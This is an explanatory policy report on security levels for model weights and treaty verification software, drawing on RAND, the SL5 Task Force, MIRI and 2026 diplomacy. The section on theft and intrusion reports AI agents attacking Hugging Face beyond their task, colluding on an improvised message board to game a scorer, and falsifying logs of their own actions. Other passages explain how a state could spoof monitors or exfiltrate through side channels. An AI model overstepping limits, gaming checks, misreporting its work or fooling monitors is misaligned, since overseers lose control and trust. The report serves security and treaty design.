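# Security standards for model weights and verification software in international AI agreements

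## What an AI agreement asks its members to protect

An international agreement on AI would set rules for how its members build and run powerful AI systems. Rival members would each want evidence that the others comply, and would need to keep their own systems out of others' hands while providing such evidence themselves. Security standards for such an agreement therefore cover the weights of the AI models, which a thief may want to copy, and the verification software, which a cheating member may want to alter. Several research groups have proposed agreements that depend on both. By early December 2026, the United States and China, the two states these groups mostly have in mind, had agreed to talk about AI risk and to warn each other of serious incidents, but their published terms include no security standard for model weights or verification software.

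### Models, clusters and the two roles

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. In training, a developer starts with nearly random numbers, runs a large amount of text, images or other data through the model in batches, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. In inference, a computer loads the finished weights and uses them to respond to a question or task. Training a leading model uses thousands of specialized chips for months, while running one copy takes far fewer. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without having paid for the training, and can train it further to remove its developer's safeguards.

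Large-scale training and inference happen in compute clusters, which are buildings or halls full of AI chips joined by fast cables to work as one machine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organization RAND, covers only activity at this scale, meaning thousands of high-end chips in use for several months. Rules at that scale apply to the leading developers but not to smaller users. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that chips are also the easiest ingredient of AI to control because, unlike data and algorithms, they are physical objects.

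Two rival states, A and B, might sign an agreement that large clusters may run only models that both states have tested and approved. When A checks B, A is the verifier and B is the prover, which owns the computers and must show that it is following the rules. When B checks A, the roles reverse. A may learn from satellite images and spies that B has built a data center and roughly how much power it draws, but very little about which model is running inside. Harack and colleagues conclude that watching from outside is of limited use for checking rules about computation, and that the verifier needs the prover's active help.

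For example, state B could submit a new model for testing. If the model passes, states A and B add its hash to a shared list. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file with a public formula. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. Verification software on B's cluster then computes the hash of whatever weights the chips load, checks whether it is on the list, and reports to A. Software on A's cluster does the same for B. The term "verification software" covers all the code, including the firmware inside devices, that records, checks and reports what a monitored cluster did.

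### Why the two assets need different protection

If someone copies an approved model out of B's cluster, the monitoring there still works and every report to A is still true, but the copy can run in a third country or an undeclared facility, with any changes the thief wants. Nobody can recall it, and the thief can copy it again. Weights therefore mainly need confidentiality, which means that nobody can read them without permission. Models that failed the joint test need it even more than approved ones, since the two states judged them too dangerous to run and the files may still exist. The bluntest protection is an air gap, where the owner keeps the computers disconnected from outside networks so that data move in or out only when a person carries them.

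Suppose instead that B alters the verification software so that it reports the hash of an approved model while the chips run a different one. No secret has leaked, but A keeps receiving false reports of compliance. Verification software therefore mainly needs integrity, meaning that the code that runs must be exactly the code both states agreed on. This is hard to guarantee because the party with the most to gain from altering the code owns the building and employs the technicians, whereas the owner of model weights wants their protection to work.

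Attestation is one way for member A to check what code member B's chips are running. Each chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about its code, and A checks the signature and compares the code with the agreed version. This requires A to trust the chip. If B extracts the key, or if the manufacturer built in a hidden weakness, the signature no longer proves what code is running. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into chips.

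The states can publish the verification code because its security doesn't depend on secrecy. Engineers on both sides, and outsiders, can then search it for flaws and compute its hash themselves. A's engineers may have written part of a program that will sit beside B's most valuable files, so B will also want to check that it sends out only the agreed report. Publishing the weights would remove all doubt about which model B had trained, but it would also give that model to everyone, so the weights have to stay secret. Some developers do release the weights of some of their models. An agreement to restrict those models would have to rely on something other than confidentiality, such as control of the chips.

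Weights also need some integrity protection, because a model that B altered after the test is no longer the model that A approved. Verification software depends on a few secrets, such as its signing keys, and its logs may reveal a good deal about B's research even though the code reveals nothing. B can protect the logs with a commitment, which means computing a hash of a record mixed with a random number and giving A only the hash. A cannot read the record from the hash, and if B changes the record, A will notice when B later reveals the record and the random number. Without the random number, A could identify a short record by hashing every plausible one until a hash matched.

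Commitments reduce the conflict between the two needs but don't remove it. Weights are safest when no information leaves the place where they are stored, but a verifier needs some evidence from there. A fixed record may still be false, so A needs a way to test it. One way is replay, which means rerunning a sampled computation to see whether it gives the recorded output, and this requires the weights. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. A standard for A and B would have to specify how much information may leave a cluster and how much evidence that information must provide.

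### Agreements that researchers have proposed

Harack and colleagues, most of them academics and policy researchers working with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, asked which agreements states could verify. They made four pessimistic assumptions: developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms will rapidly raise what a given amount of hardware can do, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work too. Under these assumptions, they sorted possible agreements into five families and rated examples of each, both for an agreement starting today and for one starting after five years of serious preparation.

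| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Joint work toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
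| Regulate | Rules on data center computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits in the first two rows arise because a state that hands over chips or knowledge has to tolerate the risk that the receiver misuses them. Pooling is easier and has major precedents, such as the European Coal and Steel Community. The agreement between A and B belongs in the fifth row, the only one that changes from a plain no to a plain yes. One scheme for making that change would require states to install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centers. They would also have to set up a mutually verified data center, a facility that both sides have checked and that can run computations on private data without exposing the data.

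Baker and colleagues start with what a verifier needs to know. The verifier must check whether the declared models and their outputs were produced as the prover claims and have the properties the rules require, whether all use of known data centers is accounted for, and whether anyone has hidden other data centers or large, scattered collections of chips. Stolen weights make the last check harder, because a thief who starts with a finished model can skip the long training run that might have revealed a hidden facility.

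Their answer is six layers of verification, each of which, fully implemented, could show compliance without the others:

- security features inside the AI chips
- network taps, which are devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The first three layers depend on verification software or on devices that both sides must trust. The other three need neither, so they would keep some value if a prover corrupted the code. They are also closest to ready, since whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that picks loyal accomplices. For the technical layers, Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified, but they expect a determined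 state to be able to circumvent those layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost everything. It has studied similar questions with stricter limits in mind. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), MIRI's Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart surveyed ways to check compliance with three example policies. They concluded that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that inspectors with physical access to data centers could often substitute for them. In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United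 States and China would cap the size of training runs and gather AI chips into monitored facilities.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which had earlier written the forecast *AI 2027*, published a long scenario called *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A" but does not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A delay that long makes heavy demands on security. If a group outside the deal stole a sufficiently advanced model in the third year, the remaining seven years would be worth much less. Verification software would also have to stay trustworthy through several generations of chips.

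These proposals agree on a good deal, but they are not independent. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, co-wrote both the Oxford report and the RAND paper, and Scher of MIRI co-wrote the Oxford report. Their shared view that states could verify rules on data centers after some years of work is the considered judgment of a fairly small field. Nobody has yet tried such verification on a working cluster with a hostile state on the other side.

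### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have so far agreed on much less. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, their governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another session due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing uses "AI".

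The announcements left out most of the operational details. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the Chinese statement was one page long. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

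On November 10 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the talks have come to the example of A and B, because a list of approved models requires some shared idea of how to test them. But the two countries can exchange test methods without showing each other their weights or admitting each other's software.

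When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterward in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. At the same gathering, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Chips and export controls remained in dispute, Ng (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi signal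 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the two presidents plan to meet again in Miami in December.

As the two governments have described them, none of these arrangements sets a security level for model weights or verification software, or provides for verification. The Shenzhen understanding would also be a difficult starting point because it concerns military uses of AI, and Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years of preparation. The rules they consider achievable concern data centers, and the two governments have announced no shared limits on those.

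## Setting the threat model: why the adversary is a state

Before two states can agree on how well to guard model weights and verification software, they have to agree on whom to guard them against. Engineers record this in a threat model, which lists the assets a system must protect, the parties that want them, what those parties can do, and what would count as failure. An owner who skips this step may spend heavily on encryption and then lose the weights to a bribed technician.

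For states A and B, the assets include each side's weights and the verification software on both sides. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose adding research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model; model inputs, which an attacker could poison; and model outputs, which a rival could use to train an imitation. Their draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, data center operators and government specialists and is named after the highest of RAND's five security levels. The draft covers the availability of these assets as well as their confidentiality and integrity, since a rival that cannot steal a model may still try to sabotage it.

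Hobbyist hackers, criminal groups and intelligence services all want model weights and verification software. A security standard for an international agreement has to treat the rival state as the main attacker, because it has the largest resources and a strong reason to use them. As the prover, the party that must show it is complying, it also controls the building where the monitoring takes place.

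Security for model weights fails when one complete copy leaves the owner's control. Failure is harder to define for verification, because a few minutes of hidden computing would change nothing. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* asks for a system in which the verifier will very likely catch any evasion large enough to matter. The paper, a working draft that MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya wrote to attract criticism, leaves open how much hidden computing would matter and whether a cheater would need one secret training run or several. Until A and B agree on an amount, they cannot tell whether their monitoring is good enough.

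### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* provides a common scale for what attackers can do. It sorts operations into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time, money and existing access behind them.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers |
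| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Standard operations of many intelligence agencies |
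| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. Insiders share a class with crime syndicates because a defender has to invest about the same amount to stop either. The scale rates operations, not organizations, so the same intelligence service may run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. According to RAND, the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations.

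Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard takes as its main adversary OC5, a group of about 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. That is a large sum even for a government, since the US Defense Department set aside at least $3.7 billion for all its cyber operations in 2020. But the draft is mainly for an AI company close to automating AI research, and a state might well think a model with that ability is worth a billion dollars.

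### The 38 attack vectors

An attack vector is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights, such as bribing an employee or exploiting a flaw in a program. RAND (2024) compiled a list from published literature and interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials, security staff at leading AI companies and specialists in insider threats. It kept a vector if a real attack had been found that used it, if several experts reported cases that were never made public, or if most of the experts who commented thought a new method was likely to work.

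The result was 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four of the categories involve ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual ways into networks and data, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

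The experts then estimated how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each attack vector. The hypothetical target was an average technology company with ordinary security. An operation counted as a success if it made real progress toward stealing the weights, even if the theft needed further steps. RAND scored the answers from 1 to 5, with each score covering a range of 20 percentage points.

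| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Reaching an air-gapped network digitally | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Using a side channel, such as radio emissions | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
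| Penetrating physical hardware security | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Taking the site by military force | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

OC3 attackers get the top score for 2 of the 38 attack vectors, OC4 attackers for 9 and OC5 attackers for 20. A company can protect itself well against criminals and still have no defense against planted employees or the interception of radio emissions, because criminals seldom manage to use either method.

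These estimates are rough averages of experts' informed guesses. The experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the weaker classes, and they differed sharply over side channels. RAND suspects that the scores are too low for states. Advanced intruders often stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts said that the public never hears about the vast majority of state attacks they know of. But the scores could also be too high, since a state that has signed an agreement would presumably guard its clusters better than an average company does.

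The scores are also for one attempt by one attacker, but a state can try many times. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 89 percent of the time.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) later applied the same scale to the theft of research ideas, such as better training methods. Its 20 experts worried most about human intelligence, or spying through people, because an engineer can give away an idea in a conversation, while weights take up terabytes. The paper also points out that a stolen training method helps only a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Limits on chips would therefore still give an agreement some protection after such a leak, whereas a thief needs much less to use stolen weights.

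### What an agreement adds

RAND mostly considered a company defending itself against a foreign state acting in secret. Under an agreement, each state can also attack in two other ways. As prover, it can deceive the monitoring in its own buildings, and as verifier, it can misuse its access to the other side's buildings. Cankaya assumes the worst case for both roles, that each party is a government working with all of its domestic companies and has the most advanced offensive cyber capabilities in the world.

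As prover, B wants to do forbidden work while its reports to A look normal. Cankaya considers running an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to catch. The chips load exactly the weights on the shared list, so checking the hash does not reveal the violation. B has to make the monitors produce false reports that will still look right when A checks them later, because A would notice missing reports if B switched the monitors off.

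As verifier, A may want B's weights, training data and research. It supplies monitoring devices and sends inspectors to places that its spies would otherwise struggle to reach. Cankaya lists three ways A could abuse this access: hiding extra data in the link that carries the agreed reports, using a side channel that crosses the site boundary, or recruiting the inspectors and guards. As a precaution against recruitment, B could insist on inspection teams of people with diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

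Both states can also give orders to their own companies. Even if a chip maker or cloud provider in B intends to be honest, B's government could force it to alter a product and keep the change secret. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to secure their weights than its estimates imply if their own country's intelligence services operate against domestic targets. A therefore cannot count a statement from one of B's companies as independent evidence, and B has the same reason to distrust A's suppliers.

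B can also rehearse by building a replica of the monitored cluster, installing the same verification software, and trying attacks in private until one works reliably. Publishing the code makes the replica more accurate. Cankaya accepts that this complicates the defense but thinks the attacker's task is still hard, because B has to find a flaw that open testing missed and defeat every layer of monitoring at once, on every attempt. B also cannot learn from a rehearsal which records A will later choose at random.

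### When the fear of being caught is enough

If a monitoring system had to make cheating physically impossible for an OC5 attacker, probably no system would qualify. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell proposed a weaker assumption. A covert adversary, in their terms, will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. Cankaya applies the idea to treaties, whose members want any cheating to stay secret. If p is the probability of detection, C the cost of being caught and G the gain from cheating, then cheating is deterred when

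p × C > G

Suppose B is considering a secret training run and values the gain at 10. If A detects the run, A will leave the agreement, resume its own development and impose trade penalties, a loss that B values at 40. To deter B, A needs a detection probability above 10/40, or 25 percent. B's expected loss is 8 at a detection probability of 20 percent, so B would cheat, but it rises to 12 at 30 percent, so B would comply.

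A can reach that figure with several weak monitors. If three independent monitors each have a 10 percent chance of catching the run, at least one will catch it about 27 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³), although no single monitor would deter B. Cankaya stresses that the defender's usual disadvantage is reversed here, because a covert attacker loses the first time it is detected, whereas an openly hostile one can keep trying until something works.

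The calculation depends on what B believes. If a year of rehearsals convinces B that its chance of being caught is 5 percent, the expected loss falls to 2, whatever A thinks of its own monitors. The calculation also assumes that A will act on what it finds, which will be difficult if B can plausibly blame an anomaly on a malfunction.

For the theft of weights, p may be close to zero, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never learn of the copy. With a 2 percent chance of detection, deterring a theft with a gain of 10 would require a penalty above 500. *Dark models* (Lee 2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder both to detect and to punish, which would lower both p and C. The covert-adversary argument therefore supports monitoring, where the designers can add ways to catch a cheater, much better than it supports the protection of weights.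 Weights need barriers that work even when the thief does not fear detection.

If the gain is so large that G is greater than C, even certain detection will not deter B. This could happen if B expected its secret run to produce AI so capable that A could no longer retaliate. Thiergart and colleagues raise a similar concern about models that could automate AI research and then improve rapidly. Detection then helps only if it comes early enough for A to stop the run or catch up, so p has to mean the probability of detection in time.

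The argument also weakens when a state is about to leave. Much of C is the loss of the agreement's future benefits, which a state planning to withdraw next month has already given up. If C drops from 40 to 5, a gain of 10 is worth taking even if B is sure to be caught. The departing state may also use its last weeks as verifier to copy whatever it can reach. A long notice period with monitoring still in place would help, as would penalties that continue after withdrawal, but protecting weights should not depend on the other side wanting to remain a member.

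### Theft and intrusion in 2025 and 2026

The public record contains more evidence of stolen know-how than of stolen weights. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model had permanently leaked. It did not attribute either leak to a state.

The best-documented recent theft shows how hard it is to prove that a government was involved. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that the theft would do so (The Standard, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The judge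 also saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one year minus a day. Even if a government had been behind this theft, it would have paid almost nothing, and C in the formula would have been tiny.

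A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes another way to acquire a rival's work, called distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. According to the agencies, six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is a weaker charge than direction, and the claim comes from one side of the rivalry. No weights were taken, but if the account is right, protecting the weights of a model that anyone can query will not stop rivals from copying some of its abilities. In 2024, RAND estimated that even an OC5 attacker had only a 40 to 60 percent chance of succeeding with distillation, and noted that the estimate could change very quickly.

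AI itself became much better at breaking into computer systems over the same period. In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead the SL5 Task Force, told a conference that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In the talk, published as *Security* (Thiergart 2025), she described this as a relatively high bar for a model.

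Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and with some safeguards switched off. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had shared an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them.

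According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, using previously unknown software flaws and login details that others had left exposed online. They gained administrator-level control of one computing cluster. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm about agents in a related test on June 27, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop.

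The incident is limited evidence about states, because no government took part and the agents were not trying to steal weights. The METR team had six days on OpenAI's premises, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the records, and did not have data on all of the activity. Still, the agents in the incident found new flaws, shared what they learned and combined small weaknesses into a path through two companies' systems, which takes skill when people do it. OpenAI concluded that defenders should no longer assume that a sophisticated operation needs continuous human direction. RAND's classes compare an operation to a number of human experts, so the definitions can stay as they are. But a small group with many capable agents may now belong in a higher class than its headcount alone would place it in, and an intelligence service with 1,000 experts would have such agents too.

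### A model as an insider

The agents' attack in July began inside OpenAI. A model that writes code, runs experiments and manages computers has much of the access of a trusted employee, so defenses against outsiders do little to restrain it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat a misaligned or compromised model, which might sabotage research or copy itself out, as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect defenses against states to address much of this threat, and their first draft includes no measures specific to it.

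In its June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents with hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or appear to finish it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face attack fits that pattern, since the agents were trying to get a passing score. But a model can do damage without seeking power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a coding assistant that shows a secret to an employee who isn't authorized to see it, and a model that leaks information when triggered because an adversary poisoned its training data.

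Verification software faces a related danger. Agents had successfully falsified part of the account of their own actions, on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the records that METR's team evaluated. If agents can alter their logs to mislead a scorer, they might also do so in a cluster whose logs serve as evidence for a treaty. B could then be in violation without having ordered anything, and A would struggle to distinguish this from deliberate cheating. It is also unclear whether deterrence would work on a model. The July agents did try to avoid detection by the scorer, but B, rather than the model, would bear the sanctions and the consequences of a broken treaty.

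### Whether any defense can last

One objection to defending against states is that no set of measures will protect a file in daily use from a determined state for years. Chips have to read the weights, people have to maintain the chips, and suppliers have to deliver spare parts, so an attacker always has something to target. The strictest measures would also slow work so much that companies might adopt weaker ones and call them equivalent. Past breaches give the objection some support. RAND lists severe ones at US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and the Iranian nuclear program, all of which had invested heavily in security.

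People who write the standards concede part of this. Thiergart told the 2025 conference that reaching SL5 would be very hard and the work was probably about three years late, but companies could certainly make attacks much more expensive. On the threat from the models themselves, Thiergart said that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but strong containment would give people time to find better solutions.

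Raising the cost of an attack is useful because even the largest intelligence services have to choose their targets. If a standard OC4 operation can steal the weights, a leading state can attempt it more than 100 times a year. If the theft takes an OC5 operation, it has to compete with the state's few other top priorities. RAND cautions that states reuse tools and access they have already paid for, so an attack costs them much less than its full price. A new security measure raises that cost only if it forces them to develop something they don't yet have.

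How much it helps to delay a theft depends on the agreement. In an open race, a model stolen after a two-year delay may be far behind the best. If the agreement has slowed everyone down, the same model may still be close to the best, so the defense has to hold for much longer. A cluster with a 15 percent chance of losing its weights each year has about an 80 percent chance of losing them within ten years, the length of the delay in *AI 2040*. An agreement meant to last that long would need defenses that improve over time and a plan for how its members will respond when they learn of a theft.

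## Choosing a security level and deciding who certifies it

Requiring a security level for model weights is more precise than requiring that they be "secure", because a level specifies the attacker that the protection must stop. If States A and B agreed only to keep their weights "secure", each would decide for itself what the word required. In 2024 RAND defined five levels, one for each of its classes of attacker, and company policies, press reports and draft standards have since used the same scale.

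### What the five levels require

RAND published a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it considers the minimum. Each benchmark includes everything in the ones below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor login, a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professionals (OC2) | Weights on servers only, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
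| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, an insider threat program, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations of leading cyber powers (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of those powers (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

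Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip, so even the machine's administrator cannot read it. From SL4 upward, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so owners have to build the critical limits into specialized hardware. This may change how they set up a data center.

The definition of SL5 is more cautious than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system is one that someone could plausibly claim can do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. Some of the equipment did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies to build it.

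A security level is a judgment about which attackers a company can stop, and completing the checklist does not prove that it can stop them. RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Suppose a company has four layers of security, each of which stops 70 percent of attempts. If the layers are independent, an attempt gets through all four about 0.8 percent of the time (0.3⁴). Now suppose that all four run on firmware from one supplier, and there is a 10 percent chance that the attacker controls that firmware and can bypass every layer. The attacker's chance of success rises to about 11 percent, but an inspector who only counts layers would give the company the same rating.

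Experts also disagree about what the higher levels require. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. If experts advising one project differ this much, inspectors from A and B could easily disagree about whether a building meets the required level.

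There is still a reason for a treaty to include a fixed list of security requirements. General security frameworks increasingly let each organization set its own requirements, and RAND notes that organizations can then reach wildly different conclusions about how much security is enough. One party can check whether a particular device is present in another party's building, but it can't check the other party's judgment about how much security is enough. The list should be a minimum, with attack tests added to catch a facility that has every item and is still easy to steal from.

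RAND designed the scale to address the theft of weights and left the integrity of models outside its scope. It also assumed that the owner wants the protection to work, but B may not want that for the verification software in its data center. An agreement that requires SL5 for that software therefore has to specify that the host state counts as an attacker.

### Where the leading companies stand

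On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3. The difference hardly matters for an agreement between states, because even a company fully at SL3 would be prepared only for attacks by criminals and insiders.

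Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But according to Faisal, the company's August risk report had described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. The company added that no leading developer could stop them. RAND's assessments may therefore be wrong in detail, but Anthropic does not claim to be safe from a determined state.

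Another 2026 assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also places the leading companies broadly at SL3. It describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach the Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, but the SL3 benchmark calls for suppliers to be as secure as the company itself, so the breach counts against any claim that Anthropic had fully reached SL3.

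Companies' own labels can be confused with RAND's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes safeguards called ASL-3, which the company activated in May 2025. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and is different from RAND's SL3. A treaty would need one set of terms, and the Chinese government might not accept RAND's because RAND has long worked on US national security. All of these ratings also concern American companies, so B's developers would need a first assessment before the two sides could compare ratings.

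Anthropic's policy recommends SL4 for all leading developers, including protection against theft by their own chief executives, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic says that it cannot commit to such recommendations unilaterally, and that the security goals in its published roadmaps are "not hard commitments". An agreement could remove part of this obstacle by making competitors take on the same burden at the same time, though each would still want proof that the others were doing so.

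### The standards now in preparation

Several groups are trying to turn the idea of a level into detailed requirements.

| Document | Status | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND benchmarks, including SL3 | Published in 2024 | Theft of weights from AI developers | Nobody |
| SL5 Task Force draft standard | First draft, 2026 | Protection of AI companies against top-priority state operations | Nobody |
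| NIST SP 800-239 | Public draft, July 2026 | The computing environment of AI data centers | Voluntary outside the US government |
| US framework for the whole AI data center | In development | Intended to cover the full facility | Not yet settled |

The SL5 draft is the only one of these that starts from the attacker that A and B would have to fear most. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes about 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, chip suppliers and national security officials. The task force wants American AI companies to be able to put SL5 into effect within three to six months of deciding to. If A and B signed an agreement that required SL5 from the first day, even a company that had finished preparing would be in breach for months. The task force also expects companies to automate AI research before they reach SL5 if they stay on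 the current path.

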